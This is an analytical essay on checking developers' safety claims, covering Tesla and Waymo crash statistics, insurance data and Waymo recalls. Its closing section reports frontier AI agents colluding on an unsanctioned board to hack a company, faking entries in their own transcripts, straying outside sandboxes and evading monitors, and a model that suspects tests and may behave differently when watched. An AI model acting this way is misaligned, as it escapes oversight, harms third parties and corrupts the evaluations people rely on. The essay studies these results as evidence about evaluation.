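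Among the BMWs, Cicchino found no significant effect of lane centering on lane-departure crashes. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is a fair summary for these two makes, but the cars were five to eleven years old, and newer systems may do better. Claims averages are also a poor measure of rare fatal crashes. In March 2026 the NTSB concluded that drivers' overreliance on Ford's hands-free system had contributed to two such crashes, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

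### What insurers found about Teslas

Only one HLDI study of Autopilot bears directly on Tesla's claims. IIHS's *Reality check* (2018) describes the study's two comparisons. In the first, HLDI compared Model S cars from 2014 to 2016, which had Tesla's first set of driver-assistance sensors, with earlier cars that lacked them. In the second, it compared claims for the cars with sensors before and after Tesla released Autopilot.

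| Coverage | What it pays for | Cars with sensors, compared with earlier cars | After Autopilot's release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property-damage liability | Damage the driver causes to other vehicles | −11% | No change |
| Bodily-injury liability | Injuries the driver causes to people outside the car | −21% | No change |
| Collision | Damage to the driver's own car | No significant effect | −13% |
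| Medical payments | Injuries to people in the car of an at-fault driver | +29% | No change |
| Personal injury protection | Injuries to people in the car, whoever was at fault | +39% | No change |

HLDI could not explain why injury claims from people inside the cars rose. Liability claims fell, which matches what HLDI had found for collision warning and emergency braking in other makes.

The last column helps check the federal finding that airbag crashes fell by almost 40 percent after Autosteer installation, because HLDI did not need Tesla's odometer readings. If crashes of all kinds had fallen that much, liability claims should have fallen too. But HLDI couldn't tell which owners had bought Autopilot, and cars without it would have diluted any effect. Most claims also come from crashes too mild to set off an airbag, so HLDI could have missed a large drop in severe crashes.

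The 13 percent fall in collision claims does not necessarily show a benefit from Autopilot either. HLDI had only nine months of data from before the release, and Tesla did not switch on emergency braking until about two months into that period.

Another HLDI result fits poorly with Tesla's claim that even its manually driven cars go several times as far between accidents as the average car. HLDI (2016) found that, after accounting for mileage, the Model S had 37 percent more collision claims and 14 percent more property-damage liability claims than comparable conventional cars. Tesla and HLDI used different benchmarks and thresholds for a crash, so both could be right. HLDI suspected that people drive the Model S very differently.

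The insurer AAA later said that some Tesla owners might have to pay 30 percent more, partly because of HLDI's claims data, Sandler reported in Auto Finance News. Tesla called the analysis "severely flawed" and objected that it compared Teslas with vehicles as different as a Volvo station wagon. This objection to the benchmark is reasonable, but it also applies to Tesla's own use of a national average.

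In March 2024 Harkey told Reuters that insurance data showed no reduction in claims from more advanced driver assistance. Claims Journal's *Tesla, Rivals Get Low Marks for Automated-Driving Technology* (2024) reported his remark alongside Tesla's claim that its cars on Autopilot were about 10 times safer than the US average. The Nissan and BMW studies can't refute that claim, because they include no Teslas. HLDI has also compared the 2019 Tesla Model 3 with other luxury cars, including a group with standard emergency braking but no steering assistance. That comparison can't separate the effect of Autopilot from the effects of the rest of the car and its owners, and none of this research isolates the effect of FSD.

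### Discounts for Autopilot and FSD

Some insurers have cut their prices for cars that drive themselves part of the time. IBTimes UK's *Tesla Drivers Get 50% Insurance Cut* argues that an insurer's willingness to commit real money "cuts through the noise". A price cut is some evidence of safety, since an insurer that charges too little will lose money. But the insurer could have set its price too low because it believed the developer's figures, or it may accept a loss for a while to win customers.

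Korosec (2017), in *Tesla's Autopilot Has Caused One Insurer To Slash Rates*, reported that Root, a startup insurer in Ohio, began offering Tesla owners a discount in March 2017 that grew with the share of their highway miles driven on Autosteer. Root based the discount on NHTSA's figure of almost 40 percent, so the discount was not independent evidence for that figure. The figure was discredited two years later, when outsiders saw the data.

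The digital insurer Lemonade launched a larger discount in Arizona on January 26, 2026, charging Tesla owners half price for every mile driven on FSD. The discount had reached Oregon, Indiana and Colorado by the end of June, according to the Star-Telegram. Lemonade identifies FSD miles through a data connection to Tesla. It justifies the price by saying that "Tesla's data shows" FSD miles to be twice as safe as manual ones, and cites Tesla's figures of 52 percent fewer crashes overall, 63 percent fewer off highways and 14 percent fewer on them.

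The discount is the same on every road, although on those figures FSD makes much less difference on highways. In the dossier Tesla gave European regulators, manually driven newer Teslas had 59 percent fewer major collisions per mile on highways than on all roads combined. If Lemonade's customers use FSD mainly on highways, those miles would be cheap to insure, and the discount could be profitable, even if the software prevented no crashes.

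Tesla's own insurance business offers a smaller discount than Lemonade. Drivers who use FSD for more than half their miles get up to 10 percent off, according to EVANNEX's *Lemonade Will Cut Tesla Insurance Rates by Up to 50%*, a post by a seller of Tesla accessories. If FSD halved the cost of insuring a mile, someone who used it for half their miles should save about 25 percent. Electrek's *Lemonade launches Tesla FSD insurance with 50% discount* treats the gap between the two discounts as another sign that Tesla claims more than it delivers. This is weak evidence, because an insurer has no reason to cut prices more than it must to keep customers. But Tesla has the best data on FSD, and its pricing does not support the larger discount.

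### Who controls the numbers

HLDI comes closest to an independent check. Its data are insurance claims from dozens of competing insurers, and no carmaker decides which ones to include. But HLDI needs to know which cars have a feature, and manufacturers don't have to encode optional features in a vehicle's identification number. Insurers also have an interest in the result, because a finding of no benefit gives them grounds to refuse a discount. That interest doesn't seem to have determined HLDI's conclusions. HLDI has repeatedly credited emergency braking with reducing claims, and in December 2019 it reported early evidence that Nissan's partial automation was preventing crashes. Its 2021 study of the Nissan Rogue found no such benefit.

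Swiss Re is a partial check on Waymo's figures, but it is also Waymo's research partner. It supplied the human benchmark from its own records, and it would lose money if it priced robotaxi insurance using a claim rate that was too low. But Waymo supplied the mileage and calls the study "our new cutting-edge research with Swiss Re". Swiss Re also stands to gain if robotaxis become a large insurance market, and one of its executives said in Waymo's announcement that the research could help "support widespread adoption". Swiss Re, Lemonade and Root also help fund IIHS and HLDI, so an insurer can work with a developer on one study and help fund independent research elsewhere.

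Lemonade's discount rests on Tesla's figures, so it doesn't yet test them independently, but Lemonade could do so by publishing its own claims data. At the human rate in Swiss Re's benchmark, 10 million miles would produce about 31 property-damage claims. If FSD halved that rate, Lemonade would see about 15, few enough to show at the usual 95 percent confidence level that the rate was below the human benchmark. A thousand customers would cover that distance in a year if each drove 10,000 miles on FSD. Lemonade would still have to compare FSD with manual driving on similar roads.

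## Waymo: failures that crash rates do not count

Crash reports and insurance claims are filed after damage or injury, so neither records a robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. Waymo's cars have repeatedly done this since September 2025, and have also driven into floodwater and into closed freeway lanes. Over the same period, the company's published rate of injury crashes stayed about 80 percent below its benchmark for human drivers.

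### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta came to a school bus that was letting children off with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near the children, and down the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from the media, since the SGO covers only crashes, and opened an inquiry on October 17. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) noted that Waymo's system was driving about two million miles a week and that similar incidents had likely happened before.

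In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release that reached most of its fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to stop them from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. The release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions, so it sometimes calculated that a waiting Waymo was in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the path. Waymo identified the problem in October and installed a fix across the fleet between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 related citations and no collisions. In December it recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

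The Austin school district had counted 19 violations by late November. In one, according to The Robot Report, a Waymo passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district said five of the violations came after Waymo assured it that a software update would solve the problem. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the November fix.

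The district asked Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times. NHTSA's head of defects investigations asked the company whether it had done so or planned to (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Shepardson (2026) reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that Waymo refused the district's request. The company believed its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers did, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its chief safety officer also cited the company's record of "12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians". That record comes overwhelmingly from ordinary streets, so it is weak evidence of how the cars behave near school buses.

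### The remote worker's answer

The violations continued after the recall. The best-documented one happened in Austin on January 12, 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. An empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up students. Three human-driven cars then passed the bus in another lane. The Waymo's software sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car passed, a worker in Michigan answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, followed by the car behind it.

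The November fix could not have prevented this, because the software had kept the car stopped until a person gave the wrong answer. Six weeks earlier, NHTSA had already told Waymo, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped bus.

Five human drivers passed the same bus as the Waymo, but one incident can't show whether Waymos or human drivers pass stopped buses more often. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's violation rate was perhaps 10 times that of human drivers. Waymo says its rate is lower than theirs. To settle this, an analyst would have to divide each group's violations by the number of stopped buses it encountered. NHTSA has asked Waymo how many its vehicles encountered.

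Austin would be a good place to make the comparison because its school buses carry cameras that record every driver who passes illegally. Officials in Atlanta relied on people noticing violations, so Austin's higher count may reflect better detection rather than worse driving.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its original inquiry with a recall query, which examines whether a fix worked. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified occurred after Waymo finished installing the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the agency is keeping the total confidential. Waymo's recall report describes 13 incidents before the update was complete, 12 of them with citations. If NHTSA counted all 13,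 it must have identified at least 14 afterward.

Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. Both statements can be true if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. Eight months without a citation would be encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and a citation requires a camera or a witness. The NTSB's separate investigation also remains open, and Koopman expected its final report to take one to two years.

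### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during drop-off. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarizes the NTSB's preliminary findings. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at an intersection and hurried across the road through the gap in front of that car. The Waymo, traveling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight, then stopped almost immediately. She walked to the curb with minor injuries. A remote worker called 911, and the car stayed until the police arrived.

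Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the child. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reported that, according to Waymo's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's "material safety benefit".

To build a counterfactual like this, an analyst reconstructs the scene and replaces the car's response with that of a simulated driver. The main inputs are the car's speed, its distance from the child when she came into view, the driver's response time, and how hard the driver brakes. The impact speed then follows from a standard formula:

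impact speed² = initial speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

If the Waymo and the human both brake hard, at 7 meters per second squared, a car going 17 mph slows to 6 mph in 3.6 meters and to 14 mph in 1.3 meters. At 17 mph, it covers the 2.3-meter difference in 0.3 seconds. Under this assumption, Waymo's claim means that its car started braking about 0.3 seconds earlier than an attentive person would have.

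That is plausible, since a computer can respond faster than a person, but small changes in the assumed response time greatly change the estimated impact speed. A human who responded 0.2 seconds faster than the simulated driver would have hit the girl at about 9 mph, while one who responded 0.2 seconds slower would have hit her at the full 17 mph.

The initial speed matters at least as much. Waymo compared its car with a human "in the same situation", which presumably means one also driving at 17 mph. If the simulated driver took one second to respond, the girl came into view about 8.9 meters ahead. A driver going 12 mph would cover 5.4 meters in that second and stop within another 2.1 meters, before reaching her. An attentive person might have slowed down because of the children, the crossing guard and the double-parked cars. But many parents in a hurry might have been driving faster than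 the Waymo.

NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo car that struck a child "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, including whether it kept to the speed limit (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). Waymo's comparison can't show whether it did if it takes the car's speed as given.

Outsiders can't check the 14 mph figure using only the three speeds in Waymo's statement. They would also need to know when the girl became visible, the car's speed at each instant, and the simulated driver's settings. Peer review of a model doesn't show that a company applied it correctly to a particular crash. The NTSB is better placed to test the claim because it has video from the car and from a school camera. Its preliminary findings confirm the 17 mph figure, but Land Line's summary mentions neither the impact speed nor the human comparison. Neither agency appears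 to have published a conclusion since.

### Floodwater and closed freeway lanes

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected that the water might be impassable, and the car slowed but drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 vehicles. While working on a permanent fix, Waymo restricted where its cars could drive when flooding was likely. NHTSA told the company to describe the permanent fix in an amended report.

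Two weeks after the recall, Waymo suspended service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas. SFist (2026) attributed the suspension to extreme weather and to Waymos driving into flooded areas, which suggests the interim restrictions were not enough.

Waymo had a similar problem with roadworks. The Washington Times (2026) reported that its cars entered freeway construction zones six times around Phoenix in April and seven times in the San Francisco Bay Area on May 18. Waymo suspended freeway trips in May and recalled its fifth-generation system in June. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and a software update began on June 16, according to the recall summary *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

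NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the behavior to the software giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognize the construction zone, or both. The first cause resembles the school-bus fault, in which a sensible rule against blocking buses overrode a more important rule to stay stopped.

Even after the June update, Waymos were involved in 11 more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 9, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Three cars entered a construction closure near Burlingame, California, on November 5. The next day, another Waymo drove onto the shoulder as it tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.

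California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard". The DMV acted because construction-zone incursions had recurred despite earlier corrective measures, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). Waymo said the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions, the Associated Press reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo also restricted freeway driving in its other markets.

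Waymo then recalled 4,488 vehicles over the closed lanes and had no permanent fix by the end of November. A second recall covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had corrected that fault before filing the recall.

Even if Waymo's cars had hit construction workers, its headline percentages would not have changed, because they leave out freeways.

### Cars that stand still

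A robotaxi can also do harm by stopping in the wrong place. Waymos have blocked emergency crews, and some stalled on San Francisco's streets during a power cut in December 2025. A stalled car that delays an ambulance may harm the patient, but crash rates do not include that harm.

California has since written rules for such cases. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, operators must respond to calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also order a company to get its cars out of an area within two minutes, and the DMV may restrict or suspend the permits of companies whose cars don't comply. Police can now cite a company for its cars' traffic violations. Counting these orders and citations could be a way to track failures whether or not they cause a collision.

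### Rare faults or early warnings

A reader who commented on Koopman's article argued for judging Waymo mainly by its injuries. The reader asked whether it is worth accepting that automated cars are less safe in a few rare situations if they prevent many deaths and injuries overall. Human drivers also break traffic laws every day. Waymo's advantage in serious crashes is so large that if one of its cars had killed a child beside a school bus, the reduction would have fallen only from 95 to 93 percent.

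That is a strong argument for keeping the service running, but it also shows how little warning the crash rate would give. The lack of collisions does not prove that passing the buses was safe. Austin had recorded about two dozen incidents by early January, none with a collision, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). By the rule of three, that record is compatible with a chance of hitting someone as high as one in eight per violation. The real chance is probably much lower, because the cars' pedestrian detection was still working.

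The argument about overall benefit is a weaker defense of Waymo's refusal in Austin. The district had asked it to stay away from schools for a few hours a day, which would have preserved nearly all the benefit. Waymo could reply that its passengers would have switched to human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. The pause would therefore have protected children only if Waymo's cars do this more often than human drivers. Waymo's safety board reviewed human violation rates before deciding on the recall, so the company could publish the comparison.

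Koopman argues that if the school-bus violations were new in fall 2025, Waymo's earlier miles were weak evidence about the risk, because the cars had driven them with different software. Waymo stated in its recall report that the behavior was new. The company had passed 100 million miles in July, and its cars were driving past children getting off a bus within weeks of a routine update.

Violations can expose a change like this much sooner than injuries can. Waymo's cars received 12 school-bus citations in seven weeks, four times the number of serious crashes in their entire driverless record. But passing a bus with nobody nearby adds as much to a raw count of citations as passing one while a student is in the road. The count also rises when a city installs more cameras.

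Waymo's defenders are right that it still has an advantage in injury rates on city streets despite these faults. Waymo's claims to have fixed the faults have held up less well. Violations continued after the updates for school buses and construction zones, and regulators had to step in again in both cases.

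## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Outsiders have confirmed the approximate size of only one of the developers' five main claims, Waymo's. The table compares the information each company gave them. The last column shows the time between the claim's first appearance and the first outside test with enough evidence to challenge it.

| Claim | Outcome defined alike on both sides | Exposure published | Benchmark matched | Crash records open | Independent recount | Result | Time to first serious outside test |
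|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autosteer: almost 40% fewer airbag crashes | Yes | Only after a lawsuit | Partly: same cars, no control group | Only after a lawsuit | Yes | Discredited; true effect unknown | 25 months |
| Uber: no accidents so far, safer roads in future | No clear outcome | No | No benchmark | No | No; NTSB investigated one crash | Untestable | About 3 years |
| Cruise: 65% fewer collisions | Mostly | Rounded total | Mostly | Partly | Attempted | Probably fewer; size unconfirmed | About 8 months |
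| FSD: 7 to 10 times safer | No | Totals | No | No | Human side only | Overstated; about 2 times in Tesla's closest comparison | 10 months |
| Waymo: about 80% fewer injury crashes | Yes, after correcting for unreported crashes | Yes, by city | Mostly | Mostly; accounts partly redacted | Yes | Holds for city streets | 31 months |

Defining crashes consistently was not enough to make a claim hold up. The Autosteer figure counted airbag deployments both before and after installation, but it failed because mileage data were missing. Cruise chose a sensible human benchmark, but nobody outside the company could confirm its percentages. Waymo differs from the others mainly in the two columns about published data.

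### Who chose the measure and held the mileage

In every case the company held the mileage data, and it usually also chose what to count. Autosteer is a partial exception because NHTSA did the calculation. But Quality Control Systems Corp. found that the agency's original request to Tesla never mentioned airbags, so it is unclear who proposed counting airbag deployments. NHTSA published neither the crash counts nor the miles. It said that about a third of the cars had been driven before getting Autopilot. According to the spreadsheet, the share was two-thirds, and NHTSA had counted the miles from before Autopilot for only about half of those cars. Anyone with the spreadsheet could have found these discrepancies in January 2017.

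Uber had a useful measure but didn't publish it. Morris reported that in March 2017 Uber's operators were taking over about once every 200 miles to prevent a serious accident. Three months earlier, Uber had told San Franciscans that its Pittsburgh pilot was "running successfully". Both can be true, since the operators were there to take over, but the public could have seen from the 200-mile figure how much the pilot depended on them.

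How Cruise's driverless cars compare with human drivers depends heavily on the benchmark. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, a study by Chen and Shladover sponsored by California's DMV, counted 44 crashes in 727,000 miles for Cruise's driverless cars, or about 61 per million miles. The study used Uber's filings for its human benchmark, and Cruise's rate was nearly four times the 15.5 crashes per million miles that Uber's drivers had in San Francisco in 2020. But it was slightly below Cruise's own benchmark of 64.9 for ride-hail drivers in the same city.

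Both comparisons have flaws. Human drivers may not report every minor collision to Uber, but Cruise had to report every contact to NHTSA. Cruise had also announced a million driverless miles by February 2023, so filings that show 727,000 through August must omit some of its driving. If the 44 crashes include any from the missing miles, the rate of 61 crashes per million miles is too high.

Chen and Shladover suspected that the study behind Cruise's benchmark had counted some human drivers' crashes twice. The study's two fleets recorded 36.2 and 50.5 crashes per million miles, and Cruise's correction for missed crashes raised the estimate to 64.9. Compared with the uncorrected rates, Cruise's 23 collisions per million miles would be a reduction of 36 to 54 percent instead of 65 percent.

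Companies also control some of the best data on human drivers. Uber's 2020 filing was almost complete, but for 2021 both Uber and Lyft redacted so much that only about 30 percent of the required data was available. Chen and Shladover therefore had to rely on Uber's 2020 filing alone.

Waymo also chose which measures to emphasize. Its 2023 announcement included police-reported crashes, where its advantage was smallest, but by the time its cars had driven 170 million miles, Waymo (2026) was emphasizing serious injuries, airbag deployments and injuries of any kind. Because IIHS had the mileage data and crash reports, it could still analyze police-reportable crashes, and it found a 68 percent reduction. Journalists could also examine the crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between August 2025 and March 2026,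 and concluded that Waymo probably could not have prevented most of them.

### Why the tests took so long

Waymo was the most open of the three companies, but it waited longer than Cruise or Tesla for a full outside test. Part of the delay came from screening crash accounts by hand, a method that Teoh and colleagues call unsustainable as fleets grow.

Weaker evidence on injuries was available much sooner. Chen and Shladover presented their study within weeks of Waymo's December 2023 announcement. In their data, Waymo had no injury crashes in just under a million miles, while Uber's human drivers would have had about 3.7 over the same distance. A fleet as risky as those drivers would have had only a 2.5 percent chance of having no injury crashes. Cruise had two, compared with an expected 2.7, but these numbers are too small to show a difference.

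The FSD recount was quicker because it covered less. Benedetti corrected only the national average and had to accept Tesla's own crash rate. Reuters (2026) reported that Tesla keeps its underlying crash data secret, so nobody outside the company has recounted that rate. Testing the benchmark is still useful, but it is a much smaller check than the one IIHS made on Waymo.

Some important decisions came before the tests. Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Musk at the meeting where Denholm repeated the tenfold claim, six months before the Reuters recount. They may have had reasons other than the claim. The insurer Root clearly relied on the Autosteer safety figure when it set its discount. Cruise had already halted its driverless service by the time Chen and Shladover presented their results.

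Customers are in a similar position. Senator Markey's office warned in a 2026 statement that people may buy or ride in automated cars because of unproven safety claims, and called this kind of information gap "a classic market failure".

### Whether openness explains the difference

Waymo's claim held up because its cars crash less. Others could confirm this because the company published its mileage. Companies with good results have more reason to publish them, so openness may be a sign of safety rather than a cause. Jang notes that studies of crash rates cover only operators that publish their mileage. If those tend to be the safer operators, these studies will make the industry look safer than it is.

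There is some evidence of this selection. Cruise counted 36 collisions in its cars' first million driverless miles, nearly all of them in San Francisco. Waymo's cars had 34 in 1.76 million miles there, or about 19 per million. Both companies had to report even trivial contacts at the time. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large, although the fleets may have driven in different neighborhoods and at different hours. Waymo is also selective about its own record, since it has published no comparison with human drivers on passing school buses.

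Secrecy does not reliably indicate a bad safety record. Tesla's robotaxi record looked better after the company released its crash narratives. Missing mileage data is a reason to doubt a company's safety claims, but companies also withhold data out of habit or fear of competitors.

Another possible explanation is that Waymo and Tesla make different products. Ten researchers told Reuters that Tesla is comparing average human drivers with human drivers who are using FSD. That problem would remain even if Tesla published all its data.

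This explains part of the difference between Waymo and Tesla, but not the difference between Waymo and Cruise, which ran a driverless service in the same city. It also doesn't excuse Tesla's sevenfold claim, because its own dossier for European regulators allowed a much closer comparison of the same product.

Five claims from four companies are too few to separate these explanations with any confidence. All four companies are American, and where the law required mileage reports, publishing them would not set one company apart from the others. The rules also changed over time. NHTSA had not yet ordered companies to report crashes in 2017, so nobody could have tested Uber then the way IIHS later tested Waymo.

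Survivorship bias also complicates the comparison. Teoh and colleagues observe that two notorious crashes were enough to damage public confidence and shut down the programmes at Uber and Cruise. A company that had avoided such a crash only by luck would still be operating and publishing its statistics. Luck may have helped Waymo through its first few million miles, but it can't explain an advantage in injury crashes that has lasted for 271 million miles.

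### Different failures need different checks

Tesla's FSD claim is misleading because it compares counts of different kinds of crashes, so the result would be wrong even if every number in it is accurate. Tesla could remedy this by publishing its definitions and data so that a statistician can redo the calculation. Publishing the same information for the Autosteer figure would have exposed its problems too.

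Cruise withheld the fact that its car had dragged the pedestrian, which recounting collisions would not have revealed. Finding such an omission requires penalties for incomplete reports and access to raw records. NHTSA had the full video the day after the crash, but access helps only if someone checks the company's account against the records.

Uber offered assurances but no public measure to support them. In its launch statement, reproduced by Robotics 24/7, it claimed "enormous potential" to reduce traffic accidents. Officials told AFP (2016) that they had trained operators for the "inevitable" accident. Without the mileage, nobody could use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on the risk from Uber's clean record in Pittsburgh. Finding the weaknesses the NTSB later identified would have required an inspection before the cars went on public roads.

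Waymo's claim is sound but narrower than people may think. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its robotaxis are "more than 10 times safer than the average human driver". That fits the 94 percent reduction in serious crashes that Axios cites, or about 17 times fewer. But the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes is between five and six times fewer, and the IIHS figure for police-reportable crashes is about three times fewer. Even for serious crashes, the lower end of the 95 percent range in Waymo's latest data is between six and seven times fewer.

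All of these figures are rates per mile, so they don't measure how much safer the roads have become overall. Teoh and colleagues point out that robotaxis could reduce or even reverse their benefit to the population by adding traffic. A reversal looks unlikely, because at Waymo's injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five times the miles of the human-driven trips they replaced to be involved in more injury crashes. But robotaxis still add traffic when they carry passengers who would otherwise have taken a train, or when they drive empty to the next pickup.

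Waymo says that its cars, which drive over 4 million miles a week, prevent about one serious-injury crash every eight days. The calculation appears to assume that a human would otherwise have driven all those miles, including those driven without passengers. If a quarter of the miles replaced no human driving, the figure would be closer to one every 11 days, before subtracting any crashes that the extra traffic caused.

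## Frontier AI developers' safety claims and who can check them now

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, also make safety claims using data they hold themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, publish a system card with most new models, describing the tests they ran and the results. Their claims are mostly ratings of a model's risk, comparisons of how often it and earlier models behaved badly, and assurances that safeguards are adequate.

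### What developers count

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. No such catastrophe has happened, so there are no events to count and no benchmark rate, and the rating rests on an argument about what the model can do. METR (2026), a California nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the argument and concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the rating. This conclusion does not imply that the risk was high. METR expected Anthropic to revise the published report.

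In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In the private version of the report, which METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the overall speed-up was more than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording matched the central estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to two.

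Developers do give numbers when they compare new models with earlier ones. In November 2026 Anthropic reported how often Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside its sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can reach. Anthropic had deliberately weakened the sandbox. According to Help Net Security, the model did this in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Claude Mythos 5 and 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. The new model's rate is 92 percent below that of Mythos 5 but only 6 percent below that of Opus 5.5. These rates are per test scenario, and it is unclear how much ordinary work one scenario represents.

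Claims about safeguards are harder to put a number on. In November 2026 OpenAI listed four claims to be assessed by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. One, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), is that "reasoning behind subversion would be detectable". Models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and developers use a second model to read it and flag suspicious reasoning. The natural measure is the share of subversion attempts that this monitor catches. Nobody can count real attempts that went unnoticed, so assessors have to provoke attempts and count how many the monitor misses. Even then, whether a catch rate of 99 percent is adequate depends on how often models attempt subversion and how much damage one missed attempt could do.

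### Where the comparison with cars breaks down

Waymo could base its human benchmark on police crash reports. There are no comparable records of how often human programmers cheat at their tasks or bypass their employer's security, so AI developers mostly compare a new model with their own older ones. This comparison can show whether the new model is safer, but not whether it is safe enough to use.

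Driving also has a natural unit of exposure, the mile, but AI use doesn't, because one task may take seconds and another days. Even counting incidents is difficult. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

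An analyst could count that as one incident or as 700. For cars, counting crashed vehicles instead of crashes changes the national rate by a factor of only 1.8. The Poisson model would also fail here because the agents did not act independently. Some agents also developed ways to fake entries in their own transcripts, a problem crash investigators don't have with cars.

The harms that worry developers most are too rare or too severe to measure by waiting for them to happen. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that a model's chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in a thousand per year would take 3,000 years of operation without one. Running 3,000 copies for a year would not be equivalent, because the copies share the same flaws and could fail together. Developers therefore measure milder behavior, such as cheating on tasks, much as Waymo uses injuries to argue about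 deaths. Injuries and deaths come from the same kinds of collision, however, and it is far less clear that cheating on tasks predicts a catastrophe.

Models also change quickly. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, where the security company Gray Swan publishes results from its own tests, has reports on two Google models dated six days apart in November 2026. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6 percent of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent, so one model's safety record would be a poor guide to the other. Waymo's averages have a milder form of this problem because they combine many software versions.

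Counting a driverless car's crashes doesn't make it drive better, but a language model may behave better when it detects signs of a test. The nearest precedent in the car industry is Volkswagen's diesel software, which detected emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, whereas a model can learn to detect tests without anyone intending it.

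The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. AISI also found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. If Mythos 5.2 behaves better when it suspects a test, its test results make it look safer than it is. The 96 percent figure alone doesn't establish this, because the model might be just as suspicious during real work, in which case its tests could still be representative. Checking that would require measuring how often the model suspects a test during ordinary use.

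AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with under 15 percent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the tests. AISI left out the runs in which the model refused, 64 percent of the total, which makes the 45 percent figure a better measure of how well the monitor works. Including those runs gives a better measure of how often Mythos 5.2 escapes unnoticed when told to, about 16 percent.

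Anthropic's 3.1 percent and AISI's results, which look much worse, come from tests that measured different things. A model can become less inclined to break out of a sandbox while getting better at it. Anthropic's test apparently measured how often the model strayed outside a sandbox without being told to. AISI's test measured how often a version with its safeguards turned off could get out undetected when told to.

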